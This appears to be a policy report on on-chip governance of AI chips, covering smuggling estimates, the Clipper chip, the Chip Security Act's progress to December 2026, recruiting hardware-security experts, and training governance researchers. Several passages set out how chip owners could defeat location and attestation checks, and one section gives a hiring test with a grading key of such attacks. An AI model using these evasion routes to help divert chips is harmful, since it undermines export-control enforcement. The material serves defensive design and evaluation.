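Whether partial success is enough depends on the aim. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. If checks had stopped half of them, China would have received 70,000 fewer chips, which would be a large gain for export controls. But the remaining 70,000, at the rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second assumed earlier, could together perform

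70,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 2.8 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (2.8 × 10^19) ≈ 3.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 41 days

If their owners could connect these chips in one cluster, they could still carry out a forbidden training run. Deterrence therefore answers the objection well when a rule is meant to slow a rival down, but poorly when a treaty must prevent even one such run.

### How far the Clipper chip is a precedent

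Critics of on-chip controls often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The National Security Agency designed it so that police with legal authority could still listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy of that key.

Every encrypted call began with a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained:

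- the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key
- the chip's identity number
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to check that the field was valid

The chip encrypted the whole field with another key that all Clipper chips shared. The police could decrypt the field, read the identity number, obtain the two halves of that chip's key and recover the key for the call. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip did not decrypt a call without a valid field.

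In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could forge the field. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze experimented with a prototype computer card that used the same scheme and could test one field in about 38 milliseconds:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

After 42 minutes on average, a user would have a field that other chips accepted but that contained no usable key. Clipper would still encrypt the call, but the police could not decrypt it.

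The flaw Blaze discovered in Clipper let owners use the chip while escaping the control built into it. It didn't let intruders listen to other people's calls or steal the government's copies of the keys, though Nvidia describes Clipper's flaws as ones that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. Clipper is therefore good evidence that owners can bypass a control, but weak evidence that thieves will steal a central key.

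This particular mistake would be easy to avoid today, because a modern digital signature is far too long for an owner to forge a chip's licence by trying random values. How the mistake survived review is more relevant. The government kept the cipher secret and asked a few outside experts to review it in 1993, but the flaw was in the protocol around the cipher. The evaluators who later missed the ROCA flaw had likewise not been asked to check the part that failed.

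CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks are not comparable to the Clipper chip, because they would not read anyone's data, need no new hardware and would operate openly. The difference in data access is substantial. A licensing scheme is closer to Clipper because it would also put a control in the owner's hardware and give outsiders the keys. A remote kill switch is more dangerous than Clipper in one respect, because anyone who stole its key could stop other people's work as well as spy on it or evade a rule.

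### Buyers who choose other suppliers

Clipper also failed in the market, where customers could choose encryption without government access. Nvidia argues that backdoors and kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and trade associations make the same argument about tracking. A foreign government would have good reason to avoid chips that the U.S. government could switch off during a dispute. If it bought Chinese chips instead, American companies would lose sales and the control would cover fewer of the world's chips, the gap that Rohlf describes.

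Location reporting gives buyers less reason to leave American suppliers. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, was still far behind them in quality and scale. CAIS Action Fund also argues that tracking could increase exports. Without it, the United States has to restrict sales to any country that smugglers might send chips through. If it could detect diversion, it could sell more to trusted partners.

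This reply depends on the government relaxing its restrictions in return. The latest public text of the Chip Security Act, from June 2026, requires the Commerce Department to recommend changes that would give exporters more flexibility, but not to adopt them. It also lets the department waive the Act's requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and the department's other powers can't deal with the foreign competition.

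### Powers that grow

Nvidia compares a kill switch to a dealer selling a car but keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Even if the buyer trusts today's dealer, the remote control will still be there when somebody else takes over the dealership. Similarly, a government might introduce licences to enforce a treaty and later use them to win a trade dispute.

Designers can limit this danger by leaving out functions that a rule doesn't need. For example, a program that can only report a location can't enforce a new rule about workloads unless somebody changes the program. Requiring several parties to approve updates makes such a change harder, if the owner's side has a vote.

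Drafts of the Chip Security Act illustrate the concern. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from July, still shows an instruction to study "workload verification methods" and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The second could have led to a kill switch. Neither phrase is in the June 2026 version, but that version still requires the department to study "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

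CAIS Action Fund also describes companies as holding the location data and reporting to the government only when they have evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June 2026 text allows the Commerce Department to verify a chip's location itself and to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip that the Act covers.

### The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May (US House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). That August, Huizenga drafted an amendment to attach it to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but the Act was still in committee the following spring.

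The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from Bill Huizenga's office. Huizenga said in the committee's statement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), that the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would require $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031.

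#### What the June 2026 text requires

In June the sponsor again proposed adding the Act to the defence bill. The text in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department these deadlines after the Act becomes law:

1. Within 210 days, report to Congress on the security mechanisms it plans to propose.
2. Within 270 days, publish proposed regulations.
3. Within one year, issue a final rule requiring a mechanism on the covered chips that companies export, or that they move within or between foreign countries.

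The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. Besides a delay check, the text permits periodic inspections, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, and other methods the department finds convincing. The rules would cover data-centre chips abroad but no chips in the United States.

Some requirements have become weaker. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, notes that the main deadline grew from 180 days in the original to a year in the committee's version. The committee's version required the final rule to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, but under the June version the rule "may" do so. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.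 But "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the department could still require them.

The department would later assess stronger mechanisms, including how much it would cost an attacker to defeat each one "at-scale". This requirement is useful because it makes the department look for breaks that can be reused across many chips. But the department would have up to two years after the Act becomes law to finish the assessment, and then up to two more years to require anything new.

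#### Whether the Act bans kill switches

The June text says that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The text also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

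The Act does not order the department to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit the department from requiring one either. A prohibition would have to say that the department "shall not" require such a mechanism. The Act also leaves the department's enforcement powers under other export laws intact and doesn't stop manufacturers from adding kill switches voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund's conclusion that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches is therefore too broad.

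#### Its status on 4 December 2026

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* reported on 15 July 2026 that the Act would be in an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. By November the Senate's version included the Act, but the White House had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Beijing has repeatedly denounced the Act and two related bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had increased support in the United States for tighter controls.

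Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the final defence bill. The day before, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. Her unnamed sources said the Act and the two related bills had undergone "minimal changes".

The Act was not yet law on that date. Congress still had to release and pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it. Eastland describes the Act as requiring a way to track a chip's location or monitor inventories, and doesn't mention a power to disable chips. But until Congress releases the final text, nobody outside the negotiations can confirm that it keeps the clause on kill switches.

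## Why is the expertise scarce, and how do teams recruit it?

To estimate attack costs under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would need advice from people who have attacked hardware. According to Ansari, policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write almost all of the literature on hardware governance, and computer engineers rarely discuss governance in their own. This is his observation, and he doesn't count authors.

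### Who writes the papers

Several papers don't fit Ansari's description. Ansari himself works in a school of computing and engineering. Rajaraman and colleagues, who proposed putting a 5G radio in the chip package, are all in Texas A&M University's department of electrical and computer engineering. O'Gara's paper has ten authors. The first four have ties to Oxford, RAND, Oregon State University, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, and the other six work at universities in the United States, Singapore and the Netherlands.

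Security companies also publish useful work, but it tends to support Ansari's point about engineers. Asad and Grunseid, whose employer sells confidential computing, measured how much the technology slows Nvidia's chips. That slowdown matters to cloud customers whether or not anyone regulates AI.

These examples show that some engineers write about governance, but they don't disprove "almost entirely". If engineers had helped to write only a tenth of the literature, a random ten papers would still include at least one of theirs about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The papers above aren't a random sample either, because papers on how a mechanism works are more likely to involve engineers than papers on treaties. A fair test would record each author's training for every paper in Ansari's review.

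### Six possible causes

One explanation is that hardware-security specialists are rare. There seems to be no public count of them, so the evidence is indirect. An AI chip company advertising for a Member of Technical Staff in security tells applicants that "very few candidates tick every box here", but that may only mean that the list of requirements is long. Communications of the ACM describes how hard it is to attract people to American chip manufacturing, which is a different job from securing chips.

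Pay is the best-documented cause of the scarcity. AI developers want people to protect their servers (Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* and OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect*), look for flaws (Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security*, 2026), and secure hardware of their own design (OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware*). Chip designers such as Nvidia compete for the same people (*Senior Security Architect*, 2026).

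Organisations closer to governance offer less. RAND's *AI Security Resident* role combines technical research with policy analysis, and a RAND policy centre also hires technical residents. TamperSec, a start-up, builds tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware.

| Employer | Job | Advertised annual salary | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protecting servers | $405,000 | 8 years or more preferred |
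| Anthropic | Finding flaws | $320,000–$405,000 | 8 years or more preferred |
| OpenAI | Hardware architect | $293,000–$490,000 plus equity | 10 years or more |
| OpenAI | Securing its own hardware | $230,000–$385,000 plus equity | 7 years or more, or equivalent |
| Nvidia | Root-of-trust architect | $184,000–$356,500 plus equity | 8 years or more |
| RAND | AI security resident | $118,500–$261,400 | 3 to 5 years |
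| RAND | Technical resident | $88,000–$145,200 | Three levels |
| TamperSec | Embedded systems engineer, San Francisco | $130,000–$160,000 plus stock options | Firmware development |

The pay gap is large, but the jobs are not equivalent. AI developers ask for more experience, and the top of RAND's pay range for security residents is above the bottom of Nvidia's range. In London, TamperSec offers the same engineer £50,000 to £70,000, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has advertised £85,000 to £135,000 for research engineers. Advertisements also can't show how many people turned down a governance job because of the salary.

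Confidential chip designs slow the research, because outsiders such as Gu and colleagues have to work out what Nvidia's engineers already know but may not be allowed to publish. Secrecy might also keep engineers out of governance work, but this is conjecture. It may also hide some who already do this work, since Ansari concedes that chipmakers or intelligence agencies could be ahead of the published research.

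Security clearances exclude some candidates, though nobody knows how many. AISI says that the lower levels of British vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residency, and the highest usually requires ten. Not all AISI jobs need vetting. RAND prefers, but does not require, that its *AI Evaluations Research Associate* be able to get an American clearance. Private companies have similar limits. For example, OpenAI warns applicants for its first-party hardware job that US export law may restrict who can do it.

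Publication incentives may contribute to the scarcity, but this is mostly conjecture. An academic can publish a new attack at a security conference, but may get little credit for telling a regulator that an old attack still works. Anthropic prefers applicants for its offensive security job to have given at least five first-author talks at leading security conferences, so a conference record helps in the job market. The Texas A&M work suggests that researchers could get credit for governance work by turning it into an engineering paper.

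Finally, many governance jobs are short-term. RAND offers its evaluations researchers one-year contracts, renewable for up to three years in total. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) is also a fixed-term job, and The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, advertised a two-year post in June 2026. On-chip mechanisms could take years to develop, so an engineer's contract could end before the prototype works. This may make recruitment harder, though this is a guess.

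### Ways to get the skill

A team building a device over several years needs permanent staff. Longview Philanthropy considered giving $2 million to $10 million to start an organisation whose own engineers would produce working FlexHEG devices within two to three years. At $405,000 a year each, $2 million would pay fewer than two engineers for three years, and $10 million would pay about eight, before taxes, benefits and equipment. At TamperSec's top salary of $160,000, $2 million would pay about four engineers and $10 million about 20.

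Start-ups can also offer equity and the chance to build something. For example, the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed a job at Lucid Computing for a hardware engineer to develop attestation tools and work with chip vendors.

Contractors suit a single prototype. Amodo Design, an engineering consultancy, has mechanical, electronic, firmware and software engineers who work for governments, universities and philanthropists. A small institute could hire all four kinds of engineer for a few months, but it would still need someone who can judge the quality of the result. For example, a chip start-up that outsourced its root of trust advertised for a *Principal Platform Security Architect* to take charge of that contract.

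University laboratories have specialised equipment and students who want research problems. These laboratories suit narrow questions, such as whether a sensor mesh detects a certain kind of drill. The sponsor should agree in advance on what the students may publish and how long a manufacturer gets to fix a flaw before publication. Otherwise a student could lose a thesis chapter to a confidentiality dispute.

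Workshops are a quick way to introduce specialists to a policy problem. O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It produced research questions for each mechanism, but no tested hardware. Longview wanted to fund such meetings because these fields "don't typically interact".

Policy researchers can also take their designs to technical events. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposed linking attestation reports with tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered a data centre. Organisers would probably learn more if they sent such a design to several specialists beforehand and paid each to look for a way to cheat.

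Secondment lets an engineer work on policy without giving up another career. RAND has recruited visiting AI security residents at three levels of experience and lists familiarity with GPUs and data-centre design as useful. Gabriel Kulp, who co-wrote the report with O'Gara and others, was a RAND fellow also affiliated with Oregon State.

Governments may need such people at short notice. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) recommends that they prepare to bring in experts during an AI crisis and lists eight groups, including one for engineering and hardware implementation. Any vetting would have to happen before the crisis, when there is time for it.

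The remaining option is to pay people to attack a prototype. Raspberry Pi used both a hired team and a public prize. A hired team can report which attacks failed, while a contest attracts people the organiser has never heard of. Longview described its ideal applicant as an experienced team that would run both its own attacks and several competitions. Longview wanted the results to convince observers without technical training.

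### Five different jobs

A common mistake is to advertise for one "hardware security expert". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) divides the unfinished work on its design into four projects:

- a tamper-evident enclosure
- a trustworthy guarantee processor
- an accurate record of the computation
- automated checks of that record against the rules

The enclosure needs people who know electronics and physical attacks, and the processor needs chip designers and firmware engineers. The other two projects mostly need people who understand AI software.

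Commercial employers already hire for these skills separately. A *Silicon Security Engineer* designs circuits that resist side-channel attacks and fault injection. At OpenAI, a *Security Engineer Host Assurance* checks delivered servers against the vendor's claims and watches for later changes.

| Job | A task in governance hardware | Experience to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Build a counter that the owner can't reset | A security circuit that reached production |
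| Firmware | Write the start-up and update code for a guarantee processor | Secure boot on devices in use |
| Applied cryptography | Specify how a chip and a landmark server recognise each other | A protocol that other specialists have reviewed |
| Physical attack | Extract a key and estimate the cost of doing it again | A published attack, or a client who can describe one |
| Data-centre security | Check new servers and control who can open them | Responsibility for a large group of servers |

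Job titles can mislead too. In the chip industry, "verification" means testing whether a design works as specified. Arm's *Security IP Verification Engineer* (2026) and OpenAI's *Design Verification Engineer* are both jobs of this kind. A governance team that advertises for a "verification engineer" may therefore get excellent applicants whose skills are in testing chip designs, which is a different job.

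The advertisement should start from something the person will deliver. Longview mentions a suitable task. An early prototype for locating chips trusted the server's main processor, and Longview wanted someone to remove that weakness, for example by having the Nvidia hardware sign the replies itself. A team could turn this into a short advertisement:

> We are hiring a firmware engineer for two years to change our location prototype so that the GPU signs each reply. The design should assume an attacker who owns the server and can open it. You need experience with secure boot or attestation, but you don't need experience with AI policy or a security clearance. You may publish everything except flaws that the manufacturer has not yet had time to fix.

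The team would add the salary and the budget for equipment. It should keep the list of essential skills short, because a firmware engineer who has never used a laser can still do this job. The list should include communication if the engineer will advise officials. The start-up that outsourced its root of trust asked its architect to write specifications that other engineers could follow and to defend design decisions to outside reviewers.

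### A work test that a non-specialist can commission

TamperSec gives applicants a task of one to two hours that simulates the job, followed by one or two interviews and a paid trial. A policy institute could do the same if it paid an outside specialist to check the task and grade the answers. The example below would suit a firmware or applied cryptography job. Candidates get two hours, with pay, to assess this design for locating chips in Kuala Lumpur:

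- All chips of the same model contain the same private key.
- Once a day, a landmark server in Singapore sends the chip the date, and the chip signs it.
- A program on the owner's server measures the reply time and reports it.
- The landmark server accepts any time up to 60 ms.
- The chip runs any firmware that the manufacturer has ever signed.

The candidate lists the ways in which the owner could secretly move 10,000 chips to Hainan, ranks them by total cost, and explains in 200 words what a repaired version still couldn't prove. The specialist grades the answers with a sheet like this:

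| A good answer says that | Points |
|---|---|
| The owner can report a false time | 3 |
| The owner can collect signatures for future dates | 3 |
| A key taken from one chip works for all of them | 3 |
| A limit of 60 ms leaves enough time for a relay from Hainan | 3 |
| Old firmware may contain a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed | 2 |
| The false time is the cheapest attack, because it needs only a software change | 3 |
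| A repaired version would locate a key, which may no longer be in the chip | 3 |
| Total | 20 |

The specialist should grade without seeing names and give extra credit for sound attacks that aren't on the sheet. Before using the test, the institute should try it on an experienced engineer and a clever colleague with no security background. If they get similar scores, the test measures general reasoning and needs to be harder. Nobody has checked whether scores on this test predict good work, so it shouldn't be the only basis for hiring.

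Candidates may also use an AI model to write their answers. A ban would be hard to enforce and might exclude a useful skill, since Anthropic prefers applicants for its offensive security job to have used language models to automate security assessments. Instead, the specialist can phone each candidate for 20 minutes and change one assumption, for example by giving every chip its own key. A candidate who understands their answer can revise the ranking during the call.

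A written test isn't enough to judge candidates for a physical attack job. The institute could send each finalist a cheap microcontroller board to attack and pay them for two days of work. The specialist would grade the finalist's notes as well as the result, because even a good attacker may fail in two days.

### Why engineers decline or leave

There is little evidence on why engineers turn down governance jobs or leave them. Possible reasons include lower pay, short contracts and location. TamperSec, for example, wants its engineers in its London or San Francisco office, which rules out anyone who lives elsewhere and won't move.

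The work itself may also put people off. An engineer at a policy institute may have no laboratory and spend most of their time writing reports. A designer could work for years on something that never becomes a product, and FlexHEG has not become one so far. Technical skills can go out of date without practice. A laboratory budget, or one day a week in a university group, would help with some of these problems.

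Other engineers may object to the purpose. Someone who thinks on-chip controls are backdoors is unlikely to build them for a higher salary, but might happily accept money to attack them. Employers could learn more by asking everyone who declines an offer or resigns why they did so, and pooling the answers with similar organisations.

### Advisers from chip vendors

The people who know most about a chip usually work for the company that designed it. A security architect at Nvidia, for example, would help design the root of trust for its future GPUs. An adviser with that background could quickly tell a regulator things that an outsider might need a year to discover.

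The adviser's employer also has a stake in the answer. A vendor may exaggerate the cost of a rule it dislikes, or favour a standard that its own products already meet. Former employees can have the same conflict. Nvidia, for example, pays its security architects partly in equity, and they may keep their shares when they leave. Makers of security products have an incentive to support new requirements, as TamperSec would gain from a rule that required enclosures. These are inferences from incentives, and they don't show that any particular adviser has given biased advice.

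Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave a regulator with very few advisers. It can instead ask vendors' engineers for facts that others can check, such as where a chip stores its key or how long a signature takes, and have independent specialists test the answers. Advisers should disclose their current and recent employers, clients and shareholdings. Nobody who would profit from a mechanism should write the requirement for it or grade its tests.

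## How can a governance researcher learn enough security and cryptography?

A regulator that takes advice from a chip vendor needs someone on staff who can tell when that advice is incomplete. This person doesn't have to be an engineer. The table divides competence into four levels by what a person can do. These levels are a practical division, not an established scale.

| Level | What the person can do | How to check | Tasks that need it |
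|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Follow a technical paper | Explain who the attacker is, what they can touch and what they gain | Literature reviews, briefings on a new attack |
| Critic | Find a proposal's hidden assumptions | List ways an owner could pass the check and still break the rule | Assessing bills and proposals |
| Specifier | Write requirements with an engineer | A laboratory can test each requirement without asking what it means | Technical annexes, protection profiles, contracts for prototypes |
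| Builder | Build or attack a prototype | Someone else can repeat the result from the notes | Measuring what an attack costs |

Most governance papers need a critic, because a reader may repeat a paper's claims accurately without noticing that they depend on the owner being honest. A specifier has to turn vague aims into tests. For example, a specifier might replace "the chip shall be tamper-proof", which no laboratory can test, with a testable requirement such as "extracting the key from a tenth chip shall take a specialist at least 40 hours".

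### What to read, in order

1. Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2020) teaches how real systems fail. The third edition is free to download, as the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, confirms. The book's website also offers the 2001 and 2008 editions, so readers should check which one they have. It links to a list of errata and to 15 teaching videos.
2. Rosulek's *The Joy of Cryptography* (2026) teaches what a security claim means. It defines security as a game, which states what an attacker may ask for and what counts as winning. The reader needs some basic discrete mathematics.
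3. An attestation specification shows who produces evidence, who checks it and who relies on the result. RFC 9334, an internet standards document from 2023, explains this without tying it to one manufacturer.
4. An attack paper shows how those guarantees fail. The full TEE.fail paper, from a 2026 security conference, is a good choice. The reader should note the access and equipment the attacker needed, and how much of the work they would have to repeat on the next machine.
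5. A certification document shows what evaluators agreed to test. The security target of a smart-card chip is suitable, and its assumptions about the user are the best place to start.

A governance researcher doesn't need to read all of Anderson's book. After the chapters on protocols and cryptography, the most relevant are those on metering, seals, tamper resistance, side channels and copy protection (14, 16, 18, 19 and 24 in O'Reilly's listing). The chapter on tamper resistance mentions chips that stop a contract factory from making extra products without its client's consent. This resembles the problem of governing AI chips, because the factory controls the equipment that restricts it. Anderson calls what governance researchers might call a reusable break a "class break".

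Rosulek's new edition has 704 pages and covers zero-knowledge proofs. Rosulek has deprecated the 286-page PDF from 2021, which is still in circulation and has no solutions to its exercises. The book's website has a free web version, according to a university catalogue entry for Rosulek. An alternative is *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, which Katz and Lindell also intend for self-study. A critic can skip most of the proofs in either book but should learn the definitions for hashes, signatures and commitments.

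Researchers who assess proofs of training will need more, and can use Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a free manuscript with videos. Two of the videos, each about an hour long, cover much of chapters 2 to 4.

### Practical exercises

Verifying a real attestation report makes the specification much easier to understand. A learner can rent a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server and follow the procedure that Asad and colleagues describe:

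1. Ask the virtual machine for a report containing a fresh nonce. The report is about 1 KB long.
2. Read the chip's identity and firmware version from the report, and download the matching certificates from AMD.
3. Compare AMD's root certificate with a copy obtained separately. Check that each certificate vouches for the next and that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate.
4. Use the chip's public key to check the signature on the report.
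5. Check that the report contains the nonce and the expected software hash, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off.

The learner should then try to get bad reports past their own checks. Changing one byte of the report makes the signature invalid. Submitting yesterday's report is more instructive, because its signature is still valid and only the nonce shows that it is old. The open-source tool sev-snp-measure calculates the expected software hash in advance. Even a different timestamp inside a program changes the hash, so a regulator can't match a hash to source code unless it can reproduce the build exactly.

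Measuring round-trip times needs only a laptop. The learner sends 100 short messages to each of several university servers, records the fastest reply and the spread, and calculates the greatest distance each server could be from the laptop. If a website supposedly in Tokyo answers a computer in London within 4 ms, the machine that answered is at most 600 km away. It probably holds a local copy of the site, which many websites use to speed up delivery. Repeating the test through a distant virtual private network (VPN) server shows how much delay a relay adds.

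The learner can practice fault injection on a training board such as ChipWhisperer, an open-source kit with published lessons. In a typical lesson, a brief disturbance makes a small processor skip a password check. The learner should record how many attempts this takes, then time how long it takes to repeat the attack on a second board.

The last exercise is to write a two-page threat model and ask a security engineer for the easiest attack it misses. The seven-day *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* planned a version in which participants would write a threat model for an AI system on the first day, then attack and defend that system on later days.

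### One claim, worked through

A critic should be able to take apart the following sentence:

> Cryptographic attestation proves that this chip stayed under its compute limit.

Suppose the limit is 5 × 10^20 operations in 30 days. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could do about twice that. The claim depends on five things.

#### The counter

The counter has to count what the rule limits, and the owner must not be able to reset it. Some methods estimate operations instead of counting them. For audits of cloud companies, Avellar and Grunewald use the formula

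operations = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves. Suppose a chip's peak is 10^15 operations a second and its firmware assumes 40 per cent utilisation when the true figure is 50 per cent. If the chip reports 4.9 × 10^20 operations, it has done about 6.1 × 10^20, which is over the limit.

Even an exact counter can be too small. A 64-bit counter can count to about 1.8 × 10^19. If it counted every operation, it would return to zero after about 13 hours, so the designer needs a larger counter or one that counts in bigger units.

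#### The key

The signing key must belong to this chip and must never have left it. Asad and colleagues explain that on AMD's server processors, a cloud company can use a type of key whose certificate does not identify the chip. A regulator who received a report signed with such a key would know that it came from a genuine AMD processor, but not which one.

#### The firmware

The firmware has to copy the counter's true value into the report. AMD's reports include 64 bytes that the software in the virtual machine can fill with any data. If that software writes "4.9 × 10^20" there, the hardware will sign the number without checking it. The report also describes the software only as it was at launch, so it won't show that an attacker took over the program an hour later.

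#### The clock

A nonce shows that the report is new, but not when the chip did the work. The regulator can avoid relying on the chip's clock by requesting a counter reading at the start and end of each period and subtracting the first from the second. This works only if the counter never resets. The deadline for replies also matters, because an owner who has a day to answer could delay the opening reading and shift up to 3.5 × 10^19 operations, or 7 per cent of the limit, into the previous period.

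#### The inventory

The regulator needs to know how many other chips the owner has, because a limit on each chip doesn't cap the total computation in a training run. If 10,000 chips each stay just under the limit, together they can perform 5 × 10^24 operations in 30 days and 10^25 in 60. The regulator also needs a final reading from each chip the owner replaces, or the record of its work may be lost.

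After this analysis, the critic could replace the original sentence with a narrower one:

> Two reports signed with the key registered to chip 4417 show that its counter rose by 4.9 × 10^20 operations between 1 and 31 March, assuming that nobody has extracted the key, altered the counter or compromised the firmware.

The new sentence is less impressive, but an engineer can test each of its assumptions.

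### Fellowships and bootcamps

Fellowships mostly teach through a research project with a mentor, while bootcamps teach a set syllabus. The dates below show when similar programmes might run again. The details come from announcements by Pivotal (a research organisation in London) and the Singapore bootcamp, and from GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* and the University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety*. Ogar (2026) describes Pivotal's entry rules, and Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) describes MATS, a mentored research programme.

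| Programme | Length and dates | Entry requirements | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, London | 9 weeks, June–August 2026 | Aged 18 or over, any background | £6,000 or £8,000, plus help with housing and travel |
| MATS, Berkeley or London | Began 28 September 2026 | Tests that vary by track; analytical writing for policy | Stipend and housing |
| GovAI, Washington | 3 months, January–April 2027 | Right to work in the US | $21,000, plus help with travel |
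| AI Security Bootcamp, London | 4 weeks, August 2025 | AI safety researchers and engineers | All expenses |
| AI Security Bootcamp, Singapore | 7 days, April 2026 | Mainly experienced security professionals | Programme and accommodation |
| Warwick | 8 weeks, July–September 2026 | Open to all researchers | £3,000 fee, with scholarships |

The London bootcamp's syllabus suited someone with a policy background better than Singapore's did. It covered cryptography, networks and GPU security. Singapore's included confidential computing and hardware governance, but the organisers wanted people who already knew security. The AI Security Forum has also advertised a bootcamp for people who want to use cybersecurity to make AI safer. One of its aims is to teach participants to evaluate proposals for hardware-based attestation.

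Applicants need to plan well ahead: applications for GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* closed on 12 July 2026. GovAI's UK programme also has an applied track for projects other than traditional research. GovAI may allow part-time participation in its Washington programme for people who already work on AI governance there.

There is little evidence of how much these programmes teach. MATS reportedly says that 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. According to Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*, Pivotal says that 70 to 90 per cent of the fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts received one, and its alumni have joined GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The figures include no comparison with similar applicants who were turned down, and selective programmes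 admit people who might have done well anyway. Organisers could learn more by giving participants the same technical test before and after the course.

Career guides help more with choosing a direction than with learning the skills. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, for example, has published guides to working in information security and in AI hardware.

### Two papers that began in fellowships

A short fellowship can produce builder-level work without a laboratory. Wayne Tee, for example, did the GPU fingerprinting research as a Pivotal fellow, with Jonathan Happel of TamperSec as co-author. The main test took about 23 minutes of GPU time on rented chips. Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error, without a deep understanding of the chip's internals, and used language models to generate ideas and experimental code. Their code and data are public, so a learner could repeat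 the experiment.

Tee and Happel could not establish that their method is secure. They expect that doing so will take several rounds of attack and redesign, and write that proprietary knowledge of GPUs would greatly help. A fellow can measure whether fingerprints differ between chips, but needs specialists to judge whether an owner could fake a fingerprint.

Bruna Avellar did part of the near-term verification study during a fellowship at IAPS. Fellows there have more often done policy work, such as writing briefs and op-eds and meeting officials, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Fully Funded AI Policy Fellowship 2025* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald needed to be skilled at critique and to know export law, but they didn't build a prototype. They looked for ideas in nuclear inspections and finance, and thanked six people for their input, including Onni Aarne and Mauricio Baker, who have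 both written technical reports on verification.

A technical reader can still question parts of the study. It rates delay checks as difficult to evade even for well-resourced buyers linked to a state, which overstates the difficulty if such a buyer can extract keys. It also has exporters or chip owners start the checks, which is safe only if the landmark sends the nonce and does the timing. Whoever writes the rule would need to require this.

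### When a specialist has to review the work

Self-study is enough to explain published results and point out missing assumptions, but not to support a conclusion that depends on how hard an attack would be when nobody has measured this. For example, a governance researcher can write that a key might be extractable, but needs someone who has extracted keys to estimate that extraction would cost $50,000 per chip.

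A new protocol needs outside review even if it looks simple, because its designer will tend to test it against the attacks they already know. Any text that will become law or a purchasing requirement also needs outside review, because an imprecise word could leave a loophole for years. If a question depends on undocumented hardware, such as how an Nvidia chip stores its counter, more reading may not help, and the researcher needs an engineer who can test the chip or has worked on it.

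A researcher can also test their understanding by changing one assumption, such as whether the owner has the firmware's source code, and working out which conclusions would change. If they can't, they should ask for help before publishing.

The reviewer's speciality has to match the problem. A cryptographer may find a flaw in a signature scheme but not know whether a drill could get through a sensor mesh. The researcher should also ask a narrow question, such as "What is the cheapest way to make this counter report too little on 1,000 chips?" If the reviewer finds no attack, the researcher should report how long the reviewer looked and whether they had the hardware, because an afternoon spent reading a design is much weaker evidence than a month spent attacking a chip.
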